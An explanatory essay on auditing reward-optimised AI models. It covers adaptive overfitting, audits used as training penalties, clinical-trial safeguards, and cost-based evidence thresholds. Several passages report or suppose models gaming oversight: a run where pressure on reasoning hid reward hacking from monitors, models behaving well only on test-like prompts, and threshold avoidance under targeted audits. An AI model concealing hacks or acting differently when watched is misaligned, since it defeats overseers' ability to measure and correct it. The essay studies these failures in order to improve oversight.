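An audit that measures the right outcome can still mislead if its results guide the model's development. A set of test prompts gives an unbiased estimate for a model that the developer chose without looking at results on that set. If those results influence the choice of the next model, the developer starts selecting for the quirks of those prompts. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues analysed this problem, often called adaptive overfitting, in 2015.

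For example, a developer has 400 saved prompts and tries 20 small changes to a model. Each change raises quality by 0.1 on a random half of all possible prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, so its average effect is zero. On the 400 saved prompts, however, the average effect varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.005. The developer keeps the changes that come out above zero, which will be about ten of them. Each adds about 0.004 to the score on the saved prompts, so the total apparent gain is about 0.04, even though average quality on new prompts hasn't changed.

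If the developer now compares the final model with the original on the same 400 prompts, the standardized difference averages about 2.5. The false-advance rate is roughly 80% instead of 2.5%. With k changes, the average standardized difference is about

0.56 × √k,

so after 100 changes it is 5.6, which would usually pass even a one-in-a-million test. A larger set of prompts doesn't help, because the apparent gain and its standard error shrink together. The developer never trained on the prompts and learned only whether each change scored above zero.

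The simplest remedy is to run the final test on fresh prompts, which brings the error rate back to 2.5%. The developer can keep using the old prompts for everyday decisions.

When fresh judgements are too expensive, whoever holds the prompts can add noise to the reported scores. In this example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 lowers the final test's false-advance rate from about 80% to about 9%. It also hides real gains, so the developer would keep a change that truly raises quality by 0.01 only 69% of the time, compared with 98% without noise. Dwork and colleagues designed a version called a reusable holdout, which reveals protected scores less often. It compares a model's score on the developer's own data with its score on the protected set. While the two roughly agree, the developer sees only the score on their own data. When the scores differ by more than a slightly random threshold,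 the developer sees the protected score with noise added.

Another remedy is to disclose less. If the holder of the prompts reports only whether a level passed, and the first failure ends the series, the developer can reuse the same prompts at every level without correction. The developer can't respond to the size of a gain, so the sequence of models is effectively fixed in advance and the proof for fixed-sequence testing still applies. The proof no longer applies if the developer also sees scores or judged answers, or if the series continues after a failure. Correcting for continuation over 20 tests by dividing an error rate of 0.025 among all the possible histories of passes and failures takes about 4.3 times as many pairs per test as using no correction, for a power of 0.9.

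These figures are calculations for this example. Real changes to a model are rarely useless on average, and reuse is much less risky for a developer who tries a few large improvements than for one who tries hundreds of small ones.

### Audits that become part of the reward

Developers sometimes use audits to train the model as well as to judge it. Wang and colleagues studied this with a Qwen policy and a Qwen-based learned reward. They audited each answer with probability p. Unaudited answers earned the learned reward, while audited answers earned the true reward, as measured by two larger reward models, minus a fine. The fine was F times the amount by which the learned reward exceeded the true reward, beyond a tolerance. They kept p × F equal to 1, so fines were heavier when audits were rarer.

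They also tried targeted audits, checking an answer whenever the learned reward scored it much higher than a second reward model from a different family did. They set the threshold to flag 5% of answers from the model before reinforcement learning.

Because true reward was now part of training, the team used two Gemma 4 models as separate judges of the final answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the trained model beat its starting version.

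| Type of audit | Share of answers audited | Fine multiplier F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none | 66.6% |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, intermediate | 5% | 20 | about 70.8% |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |

Across the random audits with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Most of the improvement came from raising the frequency from 2% to 5% of answers. Auditing 20% of answers instead of 5% required four times as many audits and added less than a percentage point.

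Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. They also attribute part of the result to a few enormous fines that dominated the training updates when audits were rare. The result is therefore a reason to avoid rare, severe fines in this kind of training, but it doesn't show that certainty deters more than severity in general.

The rare audits also show why the separate judges were necessary. The audits cut the capture index, the share of the learned reward's gain that true reward did not match, from 0.41 to 0.20, but the win rate with the separate judges rose by only 0.6 points. The index relies on the same two reward models that carried out the audits, so training could lower it without making the answers much better. A developer who used those reward models to approve the final model would have seen a much larger benefit than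 the separate judges found.

Targeted audits had the highest win rate but were no more efficient than random audits. They raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 for random audits. The share of answers audited also grew during training, from the planned 5% to 8.2%, because the two reward models disagreed more and more often.

Training can also teach a model to stay just below a fixed threshold. The team looked for an excess of answers there, with a method economists use to find taxpayers who report incomes just under a tax threshold. The excess was 3.7% with targeted audits and 0.1% with random ones. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only a first sign of avoidance. Any avoidance was also small, since the overall audit rate rose.

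A small Google training run gives stronger evidence that training can hide a problem from the people looking for it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during the run. But signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

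If the number of hacks grew in line with those signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

This pressure seems to have caused the drop in mentions of hacking, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. The run with the drop was not part of any production model, so its exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

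This kind of change undermines a harm ceiling. A developer might know that monitors catch 88.8% of hacks and adjust the observed rate accordingly. If the monitors later catch only 63.6%, the adjusted figure is 28% too low, and its confidence interval doesn't reflect the error. The developer would have to remeasure the detection rate at each level, using a method that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, such as checking solutions by hand.

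### Different behaviour under test

An audit measures how a model behaves during the audit. The result applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there. It may not if its behaviour depends on some recognizable difference between test prompts and real requests.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of real requests but never to prompts that look like tests. If nine in ten audit prompts look like tests, the audit will find a harm rate of about 0.2%. Judging ten times as many prompts only narrows the interval around 0.2%. To correct the estimate, the developer has to change the prompts, for example by sampling them from real use, and even then some recognizable difference may remain.

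### How clinical trials handle these problems

Drug companies have strong incentives to find that their drugs work, so trials have rules about who decides what, and when. The most relevant rules are in ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the draft guideline for trials whose design changes in response to interim results.

ICH expects the company running a trial to specify the analysis before the trial starts, including the number and timing of interim analyses, the statistical methods and the rule for any change. It notes that adjusting the sample size after seeing the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the adjustment.

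Trials also restrict who can see interim results. In their slides, Bretz and colleagues, who worked on the guideline, quote its principle that participants, investigators and the company should not see accumulating results broken down by treatment group. Investigators who knew a drug was ahead might recruit different patients or treat them differently.

Somebody still has to look at the results to protect patients, so trials often appoint an independent data monitoring committee. Its members see the results by group and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. ICH advises companies to discuss the planned rules with the committee in advance, but recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the committee departs from those rules. In ICH's example, a trial plans to choose the more effective of two doses. The doses turn out to be about equally effective, but the higher one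 raises an unexpected safety concern, which the committee needs to be able to take into account.

ICH also wants few adaptations in a confirmatory trial, and says an adaptive design should generally not replace a proper earlier study of different doses. Similarly, a developer could explore many training recipes on one set of prompts, then freeze a model and confirm its quality on a different set.

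The guideline still appears to be a draft. The US version from September 2025, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labeled "Not for implementation". *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies praised it overall but objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than conventional ones. ICH's decision-making assembly met in June and November 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists a different guideline as adopted in final form at the June meeting. GMP Publishing's *ICH* mentions another for November, though its list is incomplete.

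### Which safeguards carry over

Prespecification carries over well because, whatever the model does, it prevents the developer from choosing a favourable metric or stopping point after seeing the results. It would not have helped with GPT-4o, since OpenAI could have specified the same evaluations in advance and reached the same decision.

Restricting access to results is more important for a learned reward than for a drug. A drug's chemistry stays the same if interim results leak, but a model changes if audited answers enter its training data. A separate team could keep the prompts and report only whether to advance, hold or retreat. The developer would still learn a little from these decisions, but far less than from a list of scores for individual prompts. In the earlier audit with four looks, for example, the developer could infer from a decision to continue after 620 pairs that the average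 gain is below 0.119.

Developers need to see harmful answers to work out what caused them, and secrecy prevents this. The audit team can release those examples and then stop using the prompts in later tests.

An independent committee is also useful here if it can refuse to advance even when the statistical test has been passed. OpenAI wanted to release the GPT-4o update and also decided how much weight to give its testers' doubts. Independent reviewers might have made the same choice, but they would have had less reason to favour a release.

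Only part of the blinding used in drug trials carries over to testing models. Judges can compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, just as doctors can assess patients without knowing who received the drug. Patients can be blinded because a placebo looks and tastes like the drug, but developers have no equally reliable way to make test prompts indistinguishable from real requests. A model may detect differences that no person would notice. Random audits of real use come closest to blinding the model, because they involve no separate test prompts for it to recognize.

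Even a secret audit creates some selection pressure, because developers discard the models that fail it. Suppose 55% of training runs produce an honest model, 40% produce one whose cheating the audit detects, and 5% produce one whose cheating it misses. Discarding the failures leaves 60% of the runs and raises the share of undetected cheats from 5% to 8.3%. If the audit passes a fraction s of all runs, this selection can multiply the share of undetected cheats by at most 1/s.

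Training on the audit's results has no such limit, because it can make detectable cheating undetectable. If that happened in half of the runs with detectable cheating, 25 of every 80 models that passed (31%) would be cheating.

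## Error rates compared with costs and probabilities

Even an honest audit leaves open how much evidence to require. An error rate of 2.5% is a convention from drug trials, and it stays the same whether a false advance lowers true reward by 0.043 or leads a chatbot to give lethal advice. An alternative from decision theory is to weigh each possible outcome by its probability and how much harm it would do.

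### A threshold from gains and losses

Suppose the next level of optimization pressure is either good, so that advancing gains G, or harmful, so that advancing loses L. Holding changes nothing. If p is the probability that the level is harmful, given all the evidence so far, the expected value of advancing is

(1 − p)G − pL.

The expected value of advancing is positive when p < G/(G + L). If L = 99G, the developer should advance only when the probability of harm is below 1%. If the loss is no larger than the gain, any probability below 50% is low enough.

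When the possible gains and losses cover a range of sizes, the rule is to advance if the expected change is positive. With no prior information, that means choosing whichever level scored higher in the audit, however small the difference. In the five-level example, a developer using this rule with an audit of 1,240 pairs would take the step from n = 64 to n = 256 about 60% of the time, compared with 4.5% under the usual test. The developer would also take the harmful step from 256 to 1,024 about 6.5% of the time. If the two steps are tested separately, mistakes on them would lose an average of 0.0058 of true reward in total. A developer who requires statistical significance loses slightly more, 0.0072, by refusing the small gain.

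A much higher error rate therefore does little damage near a smooth peak. The calculation leaves out the extra computing each level needs and any harm the audit doesn't measure, and both are reasons to prefer the stricter test.

### What a 2.5% error rate implies

The error rate α is the probability that a harmful level passes. The expected-cost rule uses the probability that a passing level is harmful, which also depends on the test's power and on how common harmful levels are.

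Suppose half of all proposed levels are harmful, and an audit passes 2.5% of the harmful ones and 90% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 12.5 harmful levels and 450 good ones pass on average, so the probability of harm after a pass is 12.5/462.5, or 2.7%. A developer who knows only that the level passed should advance if L is less than 36G. If 90% of proposals are harmful, the probability of harm after a pass rises to 20%, and the developer should advance only if L is less than 4G.

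These averages include many results far above the threshold. If the test statistic is normally distributed, a result exactly at the threshold of 1.96 is only three times as probable for a good level as for a harmful one. When half of proposals are harmful, a level that just passes has a 25% probability of being harmful. For a developer with L = 99G, the next table gives the threshold at which the probability of harm falls to 1% in an audit of the same size.

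| Share of proposals that are harmful | Threshold for Z | Equivalent α | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.36 | 0.9% | 81% |
| 50% | 3.04 | 0.12% | 58% |
| 90% | 3.72 | 0.01% | 32% |

The costs are the same in every row, yet α varies about ninetyfold. A developer who always uses 2.5% therefore implicitly changes the cost ratio from one audit to the next.

Error rates can also be converted into costs. *Interim monitoring of clinical trials* describes how to find the sequential design with the smallest expected sample size for given error rates. The method replaces the limits on errors with a cost for each kind of error and solves the resulting problem. An efficient design with fixed error rates therefore behaves as if its designer had chosen such costs.

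### When another audit is worth its cost

The threshold G/(G + L) applies when the developer must decide now. Usually they can collect more evidence first, but this costs money and delays any gain. *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* defines the total cost of a sequential procedure as the expected loss from the final decision plus a fixed cost for each observation, and the best procedure minimizes this total.

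Suppose L = 99G and the probability of harm is 0.5%, already below the 1% threshold. Advancing now has an expected value of 0.50G. Another audit with the same error rates as before, followed by an advance only if it passes, has an expected value of

0.995 × 0.9 × G − 0.005 × 0.025 × 99G = 0.88G.

The audit is therefore worth up to 0.38G, even though the developer could justify advancing without it. If the probability of harm were 0.05%, the audit would be worth nothing, because a failed audit would raise that probability only to 0.49% and the developer would advance anyway.

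Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, prove the general rule for a limited number of experiments, which is to stop when the value of stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing. They call fixed thresholds myopic because such thresholds ignore what later experiments might reveal. In one illustration, the same threshold stopped one series of experiments too early and another too late.

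Delay can reverse the decision to audit. If the audit takes a week, and gains and losses both build up evenly while the model is in use, a 100-day deployment loses 7% of its length. The value with the audit falls to 0.82G, still well above the 0.50G from advancing immediately. For deployments shorter than about 16 days, advancing immediately is better. Chick, Forster and Pertile (2016), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, show that when results arrive late, the prior expected benefit and the length of the delay determine whether to run a sequential experiment, run one of fixed size, or not experiment at all.

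Amazon has built a system that uses this approach to test changes to its services. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a single measure of value that combines the accuracy of the final decision, the loss from occupying resources that other teams are waiting for, and the experiment's effect on customers. Each week the system recommends continuing, stopping to launch the change, or stopping without launching it. In a large analysis of past Amazon experiments, it did better than existing methods. Wan and colleagues argue that conventional error limits are too conservative for online companies, because most of their experiments are not high-risk. Such limits are also too conservative for small, reversible steps in optimization pressure, but not for a step that might introduce a dangerous behaviour.

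Costs and error rates sometimes lead to the same kind of rule. In *Optimal Tests Following Sequential Experiments*, Adusumilli (2023) considers someone who pays for each observation, wants to pick the better of two treatments, and judges procedures by their worst case. The best rule, like Wald's test, is to stop when the average difference multiplied by the number of observations passes a fixed limit, here set by the costs.

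### A fixed number of future patients

In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe proposed a model in which the value of evidence depends on how many people will benefit from it. In his model, N patients each need one of two treatments. Doctors first treat n pairs of patients, giving one patient in each pair the first treatment and the other the second. They then give the treatment that did better to the remaining N − 2n patients.

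If the treatments differ by μ, the loss during a trial of n pairs is n|μ|, because n patients receive the worse treatment. Choosing the wrong treatment at the end adds a loss of (N − 2n)|μ| across the remaining N − 2n patients. Each further pair gives one more patient the worse treatment, but the information it provides helps everyone still waiting, so it is worth continuing the trial for longer when more patients are waiting.

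Anscombe's approximate rule is simple if doctors start with no information about which treatment is better. In terms of the standardized difference Z, they should stop when

1 − Φ(|Z|) ≤ n/N.

The left side is the one-sided p-value, so the required significance level equals the number of pairs tested divided by the total number of patients. This level starts near zero and rises to one half when everyone has been treated. Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, calculated the exact optimum and found that the simple rule's expected loss was at most about 6% above the optimal loss in the cases they tabulated.

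For a learned reward, future requests to the model correspond to the patients. Suppose a developer compares two levels of optimization pressure in live use and has tested 1,240 pairs of requests, where the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 1. Anscombe's rule then gives these requirements for stopping.

| Total requests during the deployment | Required one-sided p-value | Average difference needed |
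|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.124 | 0.033 |
| 100,000 | 0.0124 | 0.064 |
| 10 million | 0.000124 | 0.104 |

A model that the developer will replace next week needs far less evidence than one that will serve users for a year. With a single look at the data, the conventional one-sided error rate of 0.025 would require an average difference of 0.056 in all three cases.

If the comparison uses saved answers, no user receives the worse version, and each pair costs only the judges' pay. A long deployment still justifies a larger audit. For live trials of fixed size, Chernoff and Petkau's formula makes the optimal number of pairs grow with √N when the number of users, N, is large, so a hundredfold increase in users justifies about ten times as many pairs.

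Anscombe's rule requires no more evidence to choose the new option than to keep the old one. In a staged rollout, most users stay on the old model during the test. Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2017), in *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, analyse the equivalent clinical trial, where patients outside the trial receive the current standard treatment. They find that the stopping boundaries for the two treatments are not symmetric in this case. They also allow N to be uncertain, which suits developers because they rarely know when they will replace a model. N should include users of any later model trained from this one, since a false advance can carry over into later rounds of training.

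### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Suppose the higher level wins nine of twelve comparisons. If the developer planned twelve comparisons, the one-sided p-value is 0.073, which is not significant at 5%. If the developer instead planned to stop at the third loss, and that loss came on the twelfth comparison, the same verdicts from the same judges give a p-value of 0.033, which is significant.

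According to the likelihood principle, this difference is unjustified because the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed results. For a true win rate w, that probability is proportional to w⁹(1 − w)³ under either plan. The developer's decision to stop adds no information about w, provided it depended only on the results already seen.

Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would err in repeated use, object that this lets a determined experimenter reach a false conclusion. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) gives the standard example of someone who keeps sampling until the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. With no limit on sampling, this is certain to happen eventually.

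The same thing happens with Bayesian probabilities if the prior is flat, which treats all effect sizes as equally plausible. A 97.5% posterior probability that the effect is positive then corresponds to an average 1.96 standard errors above zero. The objection applies to only some Bayesian thresholds, because a threshold on the likelihood ratio for a fixed alternative does limit false positives, as in betting tests.

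Sokolova and Sokolov simulated drug trials that stopped whenever the posterior probability that the drug was better exceeded 0.975, using a prior that contained little information. With 20 looks at the data, 13.5% of trials of a useless drug ended in success. To meet the 2.5% target, the threshold had to rise to about 0.998, which gave 2.0% false positives and a power of 68.8%. The group sequential rule had a power of 86.1%, but much of the gap arises because the Bayesian rule used the same strict threshold at every look, as Pocock's method does, and little of it comes from Bayesian reasoning itself.

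A Bayesian would reply that 13.5% is the chance that a drug already known to be useless will succeed, whereas a doctor wants to know the chance that a successful drug is useless. If the prior correctly describes how often drugs work and how well, a posterior probability of 97.5% is right 97.5% of the time, whatever the reason for stopping and even if the probability was lower earlier.

The reply depends on the prior being right. Suppose half of all drugs do nothing and half have the effect that Sokolova and Sokolov simulated, for which the 0.975 rule succeeded 93.2% of the time. Then 12.7% of successful drugs are useless, about five times the 2.5% that the threshold seems to imply. The discrepancy arises because the prior gave no weight to an effect of exactly zero. With a prior that put half its weight there, the posterior probabilities would be accurate at every look. Rosenbaum and Rubin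 (1984) argue more generally, in *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules*, that a wrong prior probably does more damage when the results determine when to stop.

Bayesians can add that a false-positive rate of 12.7% isn't necessarily too high. If adopting a useless treatment does little harm and waiting does a lot, stopping early may be the better choice. The dispute is then about the size of these harms, which a false-positive rate doesn't measure.

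A developer who hopes to release a model may also be the one who sets the prior for how often more optimization helps, and could set it too high. A limit on the false-advance rate holds regardless of that prior.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The US drug regulator now accepts more than one answer to this dispute. In January 2026 it published a draft for comment, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A typical Bayesian criterion for success is

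P(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The draft describes three ways to choose a and c.

One option is to set c so that the overall false-positive rate stays at a level such as 2.5%, usually by simulating many trials. Sokolova and Sokolov's threshold of 0.998 is an example. The draft suggests this approach for complicated adaptive designs that don't use outside evidence. A second option is to interpret the posterior probability directly. If the prior accurately summarizes what people knew beforehand, a 98% probability of benefit leaves a 2% probability of no benefit, and the company and the regulator can discuss whether 2% is small enough. A third is to choose the criterion that minimizes expected loss, counting the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective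 one.

When a trial doesn't limit its false-positive rate, the draft calls for other checks. The company must fix its prior in advance and can then simulate the trial under a range of assumptions, including pessimistic ones. The simulations can usefully estimate the share of successful simulated trials in which the treatment really worked. The choice of prior matters most in small trials and at early looks.

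The draft also discusses sceptical priors, which make large benefits improbable from the start. They may suit a drug when closely related drugs have failed, or when it is likely to bring only a small improvement. They may also suit a high level of optimization pressure, which is likely to bring only a small improvement after gains have shrunk from 0.639 to 0.092.

For example, if the developer's prior for the next gain is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, it has the same effect as 400 earlier pairs with an average difference of zero. To reach a 97.5% posterior probability of a gain after 310 pairs, an audit then needs an average difference of 0.169, instead of 0.111 with a flat prior. After 1,240 pairs, it needs 0.064 instead of 0.056. With four equally spaced looks and no true gain, the sceptical prior lowers the false-advance rate from about 6% to about 2%. It raises the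 required difference mainly at the early looks, much like an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. The FDA suggests that sceptical priors can replace changes to the decision rule when a design must limit false positives.

Reactions have focused on when the usual limit still applies. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, criticizes the draft for starting with false-positive rates but praises it for including expected loss. RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods* reports that the trade group BIO wants the FDA to explain more clearly when companies must meet that limit.

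### Irreversible, unlimited and external losses

If a developer can restore the previous model and repair the damage, the loss L covers only the harm done in the meantime. Otherwise, L must also include everything that later decisions could have gained. Suppose each of 100 successive steps has a 99% chance of gaining G and a 1% chance of a disaster that loses 99G. Each step breaks even on average, but the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If a disaster at the first step also prevents the other 99 steps, the loss can rise to 198G, which lowers the risk threshold for taking that step from 1% to about 0.5%. A lifetime error budget limits the chance of disaster directly, but it doesn't determine how large that limit should be.

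The expected-cost rule is harder to use when losses have no known upper limit. If the chance of a loss greater than x falls only in proportion to 1/x, the expected loss is infinite and the rule forbids every advance. Error rates can still be used, but only because they ignore the size of the loss. It is better to limit the possible damage, for instance by running the model in an isolated environment.

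Even a finite loss can require more evidence than anyone can collect. If one harmful use loses a million times what an ordinary use gains, the rate of harm must be below one in a million. Showing this takes about 3 million independent uses without harm, by the 3/N formula.

Both approaches also depend on whose losses count. Suppose the true loss is 99G but falls mostly on users, and the developer counts only a tenth of it. The developer will then accept a 9.2% probability of harm instead of 1%. A regulator could require the developer to count the full loss, but would have to check the developer's estimates of probabilities and costs. An error rate for a specified harm is easier for outsiders to verify, because they need only the test plan and the data.

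A total cost also doesn't show who bears it. In that total, a small gain for each of a million users can outweigh a severe injury to one person who never agreed to take part in a test. Jobjörnsson and Christensen report that critics have often raised ethical objections of this kind to Anscombe's model. Later versions added an ethical cost, or required the trial to end before it had used a fixed fraction of the patients. A developer could similarly cap the share of users who receive a new model before the decision, even when a larger test would lower the expected total loss.
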